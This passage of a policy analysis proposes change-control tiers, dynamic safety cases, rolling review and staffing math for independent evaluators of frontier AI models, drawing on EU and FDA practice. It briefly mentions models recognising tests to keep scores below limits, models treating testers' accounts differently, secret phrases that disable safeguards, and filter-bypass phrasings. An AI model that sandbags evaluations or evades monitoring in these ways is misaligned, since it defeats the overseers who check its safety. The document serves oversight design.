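The EU's Code of Practice uses a more useful test, which is whether the developer's reason for accepting the risk still holds. A developer that signs the code must update its model report when it has reasonable grounds to think that this reason has been seriously weakened. The code's examples include further training, access to new tools, more computation while the model is answering, and serious incidents. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before putting the changed model on the EU market. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions for models that have not changed or are about to be replaced.

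The code does not require independent evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already fully assessed. To qualify, the new model must not create different risk scenarios or score more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must not know of any other difference likely to raise the risk. This lighter route suits cheaper models and small fixes. A new leading model will rarely qualify, because developers build it to score higher.

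### Safety cases with warning signs

The code's question is easier to answer if the developer has stated in advance what would undermine its safety argument. In a dynamic safety case, the developer ties each claim to a measurement and a limit. When a measurement crosses its limit, the claim no longer holds and someone has to re-examine it. Self-driving car engineers use similar indicators to check their safety claims against what happens on the road.

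The table shows how this might work for a closed model. The claims and limits are illustrative.

| Claim in the safety case | Measurement | Sign that the claim no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't carry out a certain cyber-attack alone | Score on a set of hacking tasks, for every new version | The score exceeds 20 per cent |
| Filters stop nearly all dangerous requests | Share of test attacks that succeed each week | More than 1 in 1,000 get through |
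| Staff notice and stop serious misuse quickly | Time from the first warning to a closed account | The median exceeds 24 hours |

If a new version scored 25 per cent on the hacking tasks, the reviewers would reopen the first claim and any others that relied on it. They could leave the claim about response times alone. This would take less work than reviewing the whole case again.

Measurements can also reveal problems that change control misses. If attackers discovered a new way around the filters, for example, the share of successful attacks would rise even though the developer had made no update that would trigger a review.

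A limit can't detect a danger nobody measures. A model that recognises a test may also keep its score below the limit. A developer that chooses its own limits has a reason to set them higher than it expects its models to score, so an outside reviewer should agree to them first.

### Sorting six updates

Change control for frontier models could combine these ideas. The following example assumes a closed model that has passed a full review, and uses four tiers:

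- **Log:** the developer lists the change in its next quarterly report.
- **Notify:** the developer tells the evaluator on the day it makes the change.
- **Wait:** the developer gives 14 days' notice, and the evaluator can run targeted tests or move the change up to a full review.
- **Review:** the developer waits for a new review of every claim the change could affect.

| Update | Usual tier | Reason | What would change the tier |
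|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Notify | It can change behaviour at once, but the developer can restore the old one in minutes | Wait, if it removes a safety instruction |
| Loosened filter | Wait | The model is the same, but more dangerous requests may reach it | Review, if the safety case depends mainly on that filter |
| New tool | Wait | The model may be able to do things that reviewers never tested | Review, if the tool lets it act without human approval |
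| Further training | Review | New weights can alter any behaviour | Wait, if the training follows an agreed plan and passes its tests |
| Larger reasoning budget | Wait | The same weights may solve harder problems | Log, if reviewers have already tested the model at that budget |
| New base model | Review | Old test results say little about it | None |

The tiers depend on what an update could do, which often has little to do with how much engineering it took. Raising a model's reasoning budget may only require changing one setting, but it could take the model past a limit in its safety case. Reviewers can avoid many later reviews by testing the model at the highest budget the developer expects to offer.

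A change that only tightens a safeguard should go ahead at once, just as a company can strengthen a drug's warning without waiting. A 14-day wait would have delayed OpenAI's emergency change to GPT-4o's system prompt. The developer should still notify the evaluator, because a change meant to improve safety may not work as intended.

Further training is the hardest case. If every training update needed a full review, developers would have a reason to save up improvements and release them in large bundles, which are harder to check. Allowing routine updates under an agreed plan, without a full review each time, avoids this. Letting the plan cover training meant to improve hacking or biology skills would be reckless, because the old safety case may depend on the model lacking those skills.

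### How small changes add up

Judging each update separately can miss a large change made in small steps. Suppose a rule exempts any update that raises a model's success rate on a dangerous task by less than a tenth of its current value. If the rate starts at 10 per cent and each update multiplies it by 1.09, eight updates bring it to 10 × 1.09⁸, or about 20 per cent. At one update every five weeks, the rate would roughly double in about nine months without a review.

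The evaluator could instead compare each version with the last one that had a full review. In this example, the second update would trigger a review because the rate would then be almost 19 per cent higher than at the start. The FDA has a similar rule for medical devices. When a company claims that its new device is equivalent to one with a change control plan, it must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised, without any changes later made under the plan. An updated version can become the basis for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

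Changes can also multiply each other's effects. Suppose a model receives a million dangerous requests, its filter lets through 1 in 1,000, and the model gives seriously harmful help with 2 per cent of those.

| Configuration | Requests that pass the filter | Share that get harmful help | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Loosened filter | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| New tool | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
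| Both changes | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |

An evaluator who tested the two changes separately and added the increases would expect 280 harmful answers instead of 1,000. The GPT-4o update went wrong in a similar way.

European drug rules deal with part of the problem. If a company submits several variations together, the regulator handles them all under the procedure for the highest type in the group. But it still treats two minor changes as minor, even if they interact. For frontier models, the evaluator should test the whole configuration that people will use, and repeat a full review after a set time even if every update since the last one was small. The EU code's six-monthly report updates are a step towards regular reviews, although the developer writes them.

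### Detecting undisclosed changes

All of these rules depend on developers reporting what they change. The best evidence on how completely they do so concerns their safety frameworks, the documents in which they promise to test for certain dangers and respond to them. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' frameworks. He compared the promises in successive versions and checked the differences against each company's own account of the changes.

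Companies had published such an account for eight of the twelve revisions he traced. Those eight contained 392 changes that mattered, and readers could not have identified 252 of them (64 per cent) from the accounts. The share falls to 30 per cent if we exclude cases where the account mentioned the general subject but not what had changed. Changes that weakened a promise went unidentified more often (70 per cent) than changes that strengthened one (52 per cent).

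In one revision, DeepMind removed the example of a twofold speed-up from its threshold for AI-accelerated research, but described the thresholds as "sharpened" in its announcement. Companies also replaced nine files with altered versions that kept the same web address or version label, though only two of the changes were material.

Zhu does not claim that companies hid the changes on purpose. The exact percentages depend on difficult judgements. Claude models did much of the coding under his direction, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models' classifications often differed on whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change, though this affects the 30 per cent figure less.

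The study covers documents, so it can't show how often developers change their models without notice. Anyone who saved an old document can compare it with the new one line by line. Changes to a closed model are harder to detect because users see only its answers, which can vary even when the model hasn't changed.

Outsiders could send the model the same kinds of questions every week and look for shifts. Suppose it refuses 90 per cent of 1,000 borderline requests one week and 87 per cent the next. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in 20, which is just enough to count as statistically significant. With only 100 requests, the same gap could easily arise by chance. Testers who ran this comparison every week and raised an alarm at each significant result would get two or three false alarms a year from a model that never changed.

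Such tests can show that behaviour has shifted, but not why. The developer may have retrained the model, rewritten the system prompt or sent some questions to a different model. It might also recognise the testers' accounts and treat them differently, so testers would need ordinary accounts and new questions. The tests would probably miss a rare weakness, such as a secret phrase that turns off a safeguard.

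An evaluator with access to the developer's systems could do better by recording cryptographic hashes of the weights, system prompt and filter settings at the time of the review. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The evaluator could then make unannounced checks that the hashes still match. These checks have to cover the computers that serve the public, since a matching file in storage doesn't prove that customers are using it. A mismatch shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters, so the developer would still have to explain it.

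Zhu wants developers to list every material change to a safety framework and say whether it strengthens or weakens a promise. A similar list for models would record each change to the weights, prompt, filters, tools and reasoning budget, and whether it loosened a safeguard or made the model more capable. Evaluators could then compare the list with the codes they had recorded, instead of inferring the changes from the model's answers alone.

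## How could review keep pace with model releases?

Change control reduces the number of reviews, but each new leading model would still need one, and its successor would follow about 75 days later. Drug regulators have occasionally finished a review in less time.

### Rolling review of COVID-19 vaccines

In a rolling review, the regulator assesses evidence as the company produces it instead of waiting for a complete application. During the pandemic, for example, a company could submit laboratory data on a vaccine while its main clinical trial was still running.

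*A scoping review of authorisation pathway for COVID-19 vaccines among selected countries* (Suphap, Luksameesate and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 routes to authorisation in 20 countries, and 85 per cent of them allowed rolling submission. Regulators took 10 to 84 days to review their first COVID-19 vaccine, 3 to 27 times as fast as a standard review.

These figures probably understate how long the work took. If a regulator counts from the formal application, it leaves out the weeks it already spent on earlier parts of the evidence. All 24 routes also led to an emergency, conditional or temporary authorisation, which regulators can grant on less evidence than a full approval needs.

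Rolling review also takes a lot of staff time. Between 2020 and May 2023, the EMA handled 58 packages of rolling evidence but only 13 initial applications for COVID-19 medicines, according to *COVID-19 Lessons learned*, a joint report by the EMA and the heads of Europe's national medicines agencies. The EMA also cut the time for scientific advice to developers from 40 to 70 days to at most 20. To do this, European regulators had to find many more assessors while trying to avoid a backlog of other medicines. The EMA would need more resources to use rolling reviews more widely, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA ‘Needs More Resources’ If EU Rolling Reviews Are To Be Used*.

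### Real-time oncology review

The FDA has used a similar method for cancer drugs since February 2018. In real-time oncology review, a company sends key datasets and a draft label soon after a trial ends, and the FDA starts checking them before the rest of the application arrives. The official review clock starts only when the final part is submitted. At first, the FDA chose drugs that seemed much better than existing treatments and had simple trials with easily interpreted results.

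*Maximizing Regulatory Review Efficiency* (Gao, Roberts and Guy, 2022) found that the first ten new molecular entities in the scheme were approved an average of 7.15 months after the final part of the application arrived, slightly under the eight-month goal for priority drugs. One drug took 16 months because pandemic travel restrictions prevented a factory inspection. Excluding that drug, the average was about six months.

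But other urgent cancer drugs were reviewed just as quickly. In 2020, reviews took an average of 6.0 months for five new drugs in the scheme and 6.03 months for nine priority drugs outside it. Gao and colleagues worked for Roche and its subsidiary Genentech, which had used the scheme several times, so they had no obvious reason to understate its benefits.

*Premarket Evidence and Postmarketing Requirements for Real-Time Oncology Review Indication Approvals* cites other research that links the scheme to shorter approval times, but drugs in the scheme often also have priority review. According to *US Food and Drug Administration Review Time of Supplemental New Indication Approvals*, all 12 new uses for existing drugs that went through the scheme between 2017 and 2019 had it. The scheme's clearest benefit is that the FDA can raise problems before the review clock starts, while the company still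 has time to respond.

### The national priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced national priority vouchers, a much faster scheme under which it aimed to decide on selected drugs within one or two months of accepting a complete application. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists rolling review and closer contact with reviewers among the benefits for companies.

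Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill Foundayo shows how fast the national priority voucher program could be. The FDA approved it in April 2026, 50 days after filing and 294 days before its goal date (FDA, 2026). The goal date suggests Lilly submitted the application about 70 days before approval. By November the agency had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual, according to McGovern's *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (2026).

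The reviews were this fast partly because FDA staff deliberately picked some early drugs that they could review quickly (Perrone, 2026, *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*). The drug centre had lost 20 per cent of its staff over the previous year, so fewer reviewers had to divide their time between urgent files and all their other work.

Lilly asked the FDA to cut its usual 60-day check for completeness to one week, and they agreed on two weeks. One person involved told Perrone that important chemistry data seemed to be missing, and that a senior official said reviewers could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. People familiar with the process also said senior officials, not staff reviewers, voted on approvals. The FDA says in its description of the scheme that the decision stays with the relevant product centre.

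The deadlines moved when reviewers found problems. Reuters reported that by January 2026, four of at least seven reviews under way had been delayed. The FDA delayed a Sanofi diabetes drug by more than a month after reports of side effects, including a death. Two experts told Reuters they found the delays reassuring because they had doubted that such short reviews could be rigorous.

Others objected to the timetable itself. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called it almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. In a letter on the website of the consumer group CSPI (2026), the signatories warned of dangers to consumers and political influence over which drugs got vouchers. The health department says the pilot continues, but the FDA has awarded no new vouchers since May, and career scientists again control the timetable for the nine drugs still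 in the scheme. The scheme is good evidence that a review can take two months, but it is too recent to show whether the approvals were as sound as slower ones.

### What made these reviews fast

In all three cases, reviewers started examining the evidence early. This should work at least as well for AI, because a developer can give outsiders an early version of a model while training continues. However, Gao and colleagues note that the FDA could not begin its in-depth review until the key datasets arrived. Similarly, an AI evaluator can learn only a limited amount before getting something close to the final model.

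The agencies also review these products ahead of others, which works only for a few products at a time. When the FDA moves one drug to the front, the others wait longer. If every leading AI model is urgent, an evaluator has little work that can wait and needs more staff instead.

The FDA could judge a cancer drug by whether it shrank tumours or delayed the disease. Such simple evidence is harder to get for a frontier model, because there is no comparable measure of catastrophic risk.

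Regulators can also share work. Of 31 cancer applications in real-time review, 21 were also in a programme that let the FDA share its analyses with other countries' agencies. CAISI and UK AISI could similarly split the tests of a model between them, provided the developer let them exchange results.

### Submitting evidence during development

Belfield (2024) suggests in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that review could begin before a large training run. The developer would submit a safety case for the training, covering the abilities it expects the model to have, its security and its plans for testing. Independent evaluators would test the model during training, and a regulator might later decide whether to allow its release.

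Belfield expected each company to do only one or two frontier training runs a year. Leading models now come out more often, partly because developers can improve a model without training a new one from scratch. Evidence about a large training run could therefore support several releases, as long as reviewers checked what later training had changed.

The developer and the evaluator should also agree on a list of tests before the developer knows the results. As Carpenter and Ezell explain, companies must register drugs with the FDA before testing them on people, so it is hard to run a trial without the agency knowing. But an AI developer can run a hundred tests in private and submit the ten that look best. With the list, the evaluator would know which results were missing.

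### A standing safety case

Much of a developer's safety case stays the same from one model to the next. A standing safety case is a single document covering the developer's models, safeguards, security and monitoring. The evaluator reviews the whole document once a year. For each release in between, the developer submits a difference file that lists the changes, the claims they affect and the new evidence for those claims.

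The table shows how reviewers might treat one new model. The scores and claims are illustrative.

| Claim in the standing case | What has changed | What reviewers do |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't carry out a certain cyber-attack alone | Its score on hacking tasks has risen from 12 to 17 per cent, against a limit of 20 | Repeat the tests and try to get a higher score |
| Filters stop nearly all dangerous requests | The filters are the same, but the model understands disguised requests better | Try new attacks on the filters |
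| Thieves are unlikely to copy the weights | The security is the same, but the weights are more valuable | Check that the security is still strong enough |
| Staff respond quickly to misuse | Nothing relevant | Check recent response times |

The file has to cover the claims rather than the components, because a safeguard can become inadequate without changing. In the example, the filters and security are the same as before, but the model is more capable.

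A difference review saves the most work when the safety case relies on safeguards. If the case relies instead on the model being unable to do something dangerous, a comfortable margin could disappear within two or three releases, and the evaluator would then need to review a new argument in full.

A short, factual file also saves time. In real-time oncology review, companies fill in a summary of at most 100 pages for a new drug, and the FDA checks it against the full study reports. The agency advises companies to leave out promotional language and unnecessary data, because everything they include takes time to verify.

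### Clocks for different risks

The evaluator could vary the review time by model. It could allow 10 days for a cheap model that is no more capable than one it has already reviewed, and 30 days for a new leading model. A model that crosses a danger limit in the safety case, or whose weights the developer plans to publish, might need 60 days.

The FDA sets its shortest review deadlines for drugs that promise the greatest benefit. With frontier AI, the most useful model may also be the most dangerous, so setting deadlines by expected benefit would give reviewers the least time for the hardest cases.

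As in European drug review, the clock should stop while the developer answers a serious question, but only up to a limit.

Some of the review can continue after release. For example, the evaluator could study how people misuse the model and whether its filters stop real attackers. This helps only with risks that the developer can still correct. Drug companies have often failed to finish the studies they promised to do after approval, so the developer's permission to keep offering the model should lapse if it doesn't supply the data on time.

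### How many teams would it take?

The minimum number of teams depends on how much work the reviews involve:

teams = reviews a year × team-weeks per review ÷ working weeks per team

At the pace METR worked on Anthropic's August report, a team of ten would need about 11 weeks for a full review of four risks. Assume that each team works 46 weeks a year, six developers submit a total of 24 models, and a difference review takes four weeks.

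| Method | Team-weeks a year | Minimum number of teams |
|---|---|---|
| 24 full reviews | 24 × 11 = 264 | 5.7 |
| 6 full reviews and 18 difference reviews | (6 × 11) + (18 × 4) = 138 | 3.0 |

The second method needs about half the staff, but three teams would have no spare time. Four teams would be busy 75 per cent of the time and would cost about $12 million a year at the FDA's full cost per person, slightly more than CAISI's 2026 budget. AI specialists would probably cost more.

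### Why busy teams cause long waits

Developers release models at uneven intervals. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, released leading models eight days apart in November 2026. A review team that is almost always busy falls further behind each time two releases come close together, because it has little spare time to catch up.

A standard formula for a single team estimates how long a model waits before its review starts:

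average wait = average review length × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

Here *u* is the share of the team's time spent on reviews. The formula assumes that models arrive at random and that some reviews take much longer than others. The table applies the formula to one team whose reviews take four weeks on average.

| Reviews a year | Weeks of work, out of 46 | Share of time in use | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|
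| 6 | 24 | 52% | 4 weeks |
| 8 | 32 | 70% | 9 weeks |
| 10 | 40 | 87% | 27 weeks |
| 11 | 44 | 96% | 88 weeks |

With ten reviews a year, *u* is 40 ÷ 46, or 0.87. The team is busy for 40 weeks and free for six, so the average wait is 4 × 40 ÷ 6, or about 27 weeks. An eleventh review more than triples the average wait, to 88 weeks, though this is a long-run average that waits would take years to reach. If every review took exactly four weeks, the waits would be half as long but would rise just as steeply.

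Waits are shorter when teams share a queue, because a model can go to whichever team is free. With four teams and the mix of full and difference reviews above, the multi-team version of the formula gives an average wait of about three weeks. If developers submitted 30 models instead of 24, the teams would be busy 94 per cent of the time and the wait would rise to about 20 weeks.

Even a three-week wait would use up most of a 30-day window. Adding a fifth team would cost roughly $3 million a year and cut the wait for 24 models to about five days. An evaluator with fixed deadlines should therefore plan for some idle time, even though legislators may see it as waste. Developers could also book review dates in advance, but many might miss them, as drug companies in Europe do.

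### A 30-day review, day by day

The following calendar is for a closed model from a developer with a standing safety case. The reviewers do about a week of work before the review period starts and about three weeks after.

| Date in 2027 | Day of the clock | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 19 April | Not started | The developer sends a draft difference file, and the evaluator agrees on the list of tests |
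| 26 April | Not started | The developer starts a 30-day trial of how much an early version helps people with a dangerous biology task |
| 3 May | Not started | The evaluator gets the early version and prepares its tests |
| 26 May | Not started | The trial ends, and the developer sends the results over the next few days |
| 1 June | 0 | The developer submits the final model and the complete file |
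| 4 June | 3 | The evaluator confirms that nothing is missing |
| 11 June | 10 | The evaluator finishes repeating the most important tests on the final model |
| 21 June | 20 | The developer receives a draft report |
| 25 June | 24 | The developer returns corrections and marks any secrets |
| 1 July | 30 | The evaluator announces its decision |

The final window is short because the slowest work comes before it. The trial with human participants alone would have filled the 30 days. If the evaluator found on 4 June that an important document was missing, the 30 days would start again when the document arrived.

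The whole process takes 73 days, slightly less than the time between releases of leading models. A team could therefore finish reviewing one model just before the same developer sent the first evidence about the next.

### A serious finding on day 28

Now suppose that on 29 June, day 28, the reviewers find a way of phrasing requests that gets past the cybersecurity filter in 40 of 100 attempts. The safety case relies on the filter failing less than once in 1,000 attempts. The review would then continue as follows.

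| Date in 2027 | Day of the clock | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 29 June | 28 | The evaluator reports the fault and stops the clock |
| 9 July | 28 | The developer submits a repaired filter, and the clock restarts |
| 16 July | 35 | The evaluator announces its decision |

Two days would not be enough to test a new filter, so the rules in this example guarantee at least seven days after a major repair. The FDA can extend a drug's goal date for a similar reason. The model's review takes 35 active days and 45 elapsed days, and the launch is delayed by 15 days. If the repair doesn't work, the evaluator can refuse a full release or allow a limited one that excludes help with hacking.

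The delay also affects the next model. If the developer keeps to its 75-day schedule, the first evidence about the successor arrives on 3 July, so the team has to handle two models until 16 July. One late finding can use up the spare time that keeps the queue short.

The seven-day guarantee should apply only when a finding contradicts a specific claim in the safety case. Otherwise, reviewers might save ordinary questions for the last week to get more time, and developers might submit weak safeguards, expecting a chance to repair them.

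### Early evidence can be wrong

Reviewers may see a different version of a model in May from the one people use in July. The evaluator can catch some of the changes by repeating the automated tests on the final model, but does not have enough time left to repeat the human trial.

One safeguard is to agree in advance how much the final model may differ from the early version used in the trial. If it scores noticeably higher on automated biology tests, for example, the trial results no longer count, and the developer must run a new trial or block that kind of help. This rule would sometimes delay a launch by a month or more, so developers would have a reason to finish risky training early.

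### Close contact and independence

Rolling review involves frequent contact between reviewers and the company. For one cancer drug, the FDA agreed to calls with Novartis every two weeks. Such calls can resolve misunderstandings quickly, but reviewers who have helped design a test may be reluctant to criticise it later. A company can also use close contact to push for speed, as Lilly did when it pressed the FDA on its timetable.

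The evaluator could have one group advise the developer and another make the decision. It could also publish a record of their meetings and move teams between developers every year or two. A small evaluator would find all of this difficult, and teams that move would lose some of the familiarity that makes difference reviews quick. A separate decision-maker is probably worth the difficulty, because it leaves the technical team free to talk to the developer.

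### Understated differences

The quality of a difference review is limited by the list of differences, which the developer writes. Zhu's study of safety frameworks suggests that companies' accounts of changes are often incomplete, even when they don't intend to mislead. A developer may also wrongly believe that a change doesn't affect a claim.

The evaluator should therefore compare the old and new configurations itself and run a fixed set of tests on every release. It could also examine in full a random sample of the claims that the developer lists as unaffected. Suppose the developer lists ten such claims and is wrong about one. Checking two at random gives a 20 per cent chance of finding the error in any one release. If the same error remained through five releases, about a year's worth of leading models, the chance of finding it would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. A dangerous error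 could still go unnoticed for months, so the evaluator should check the most important claims at every release.
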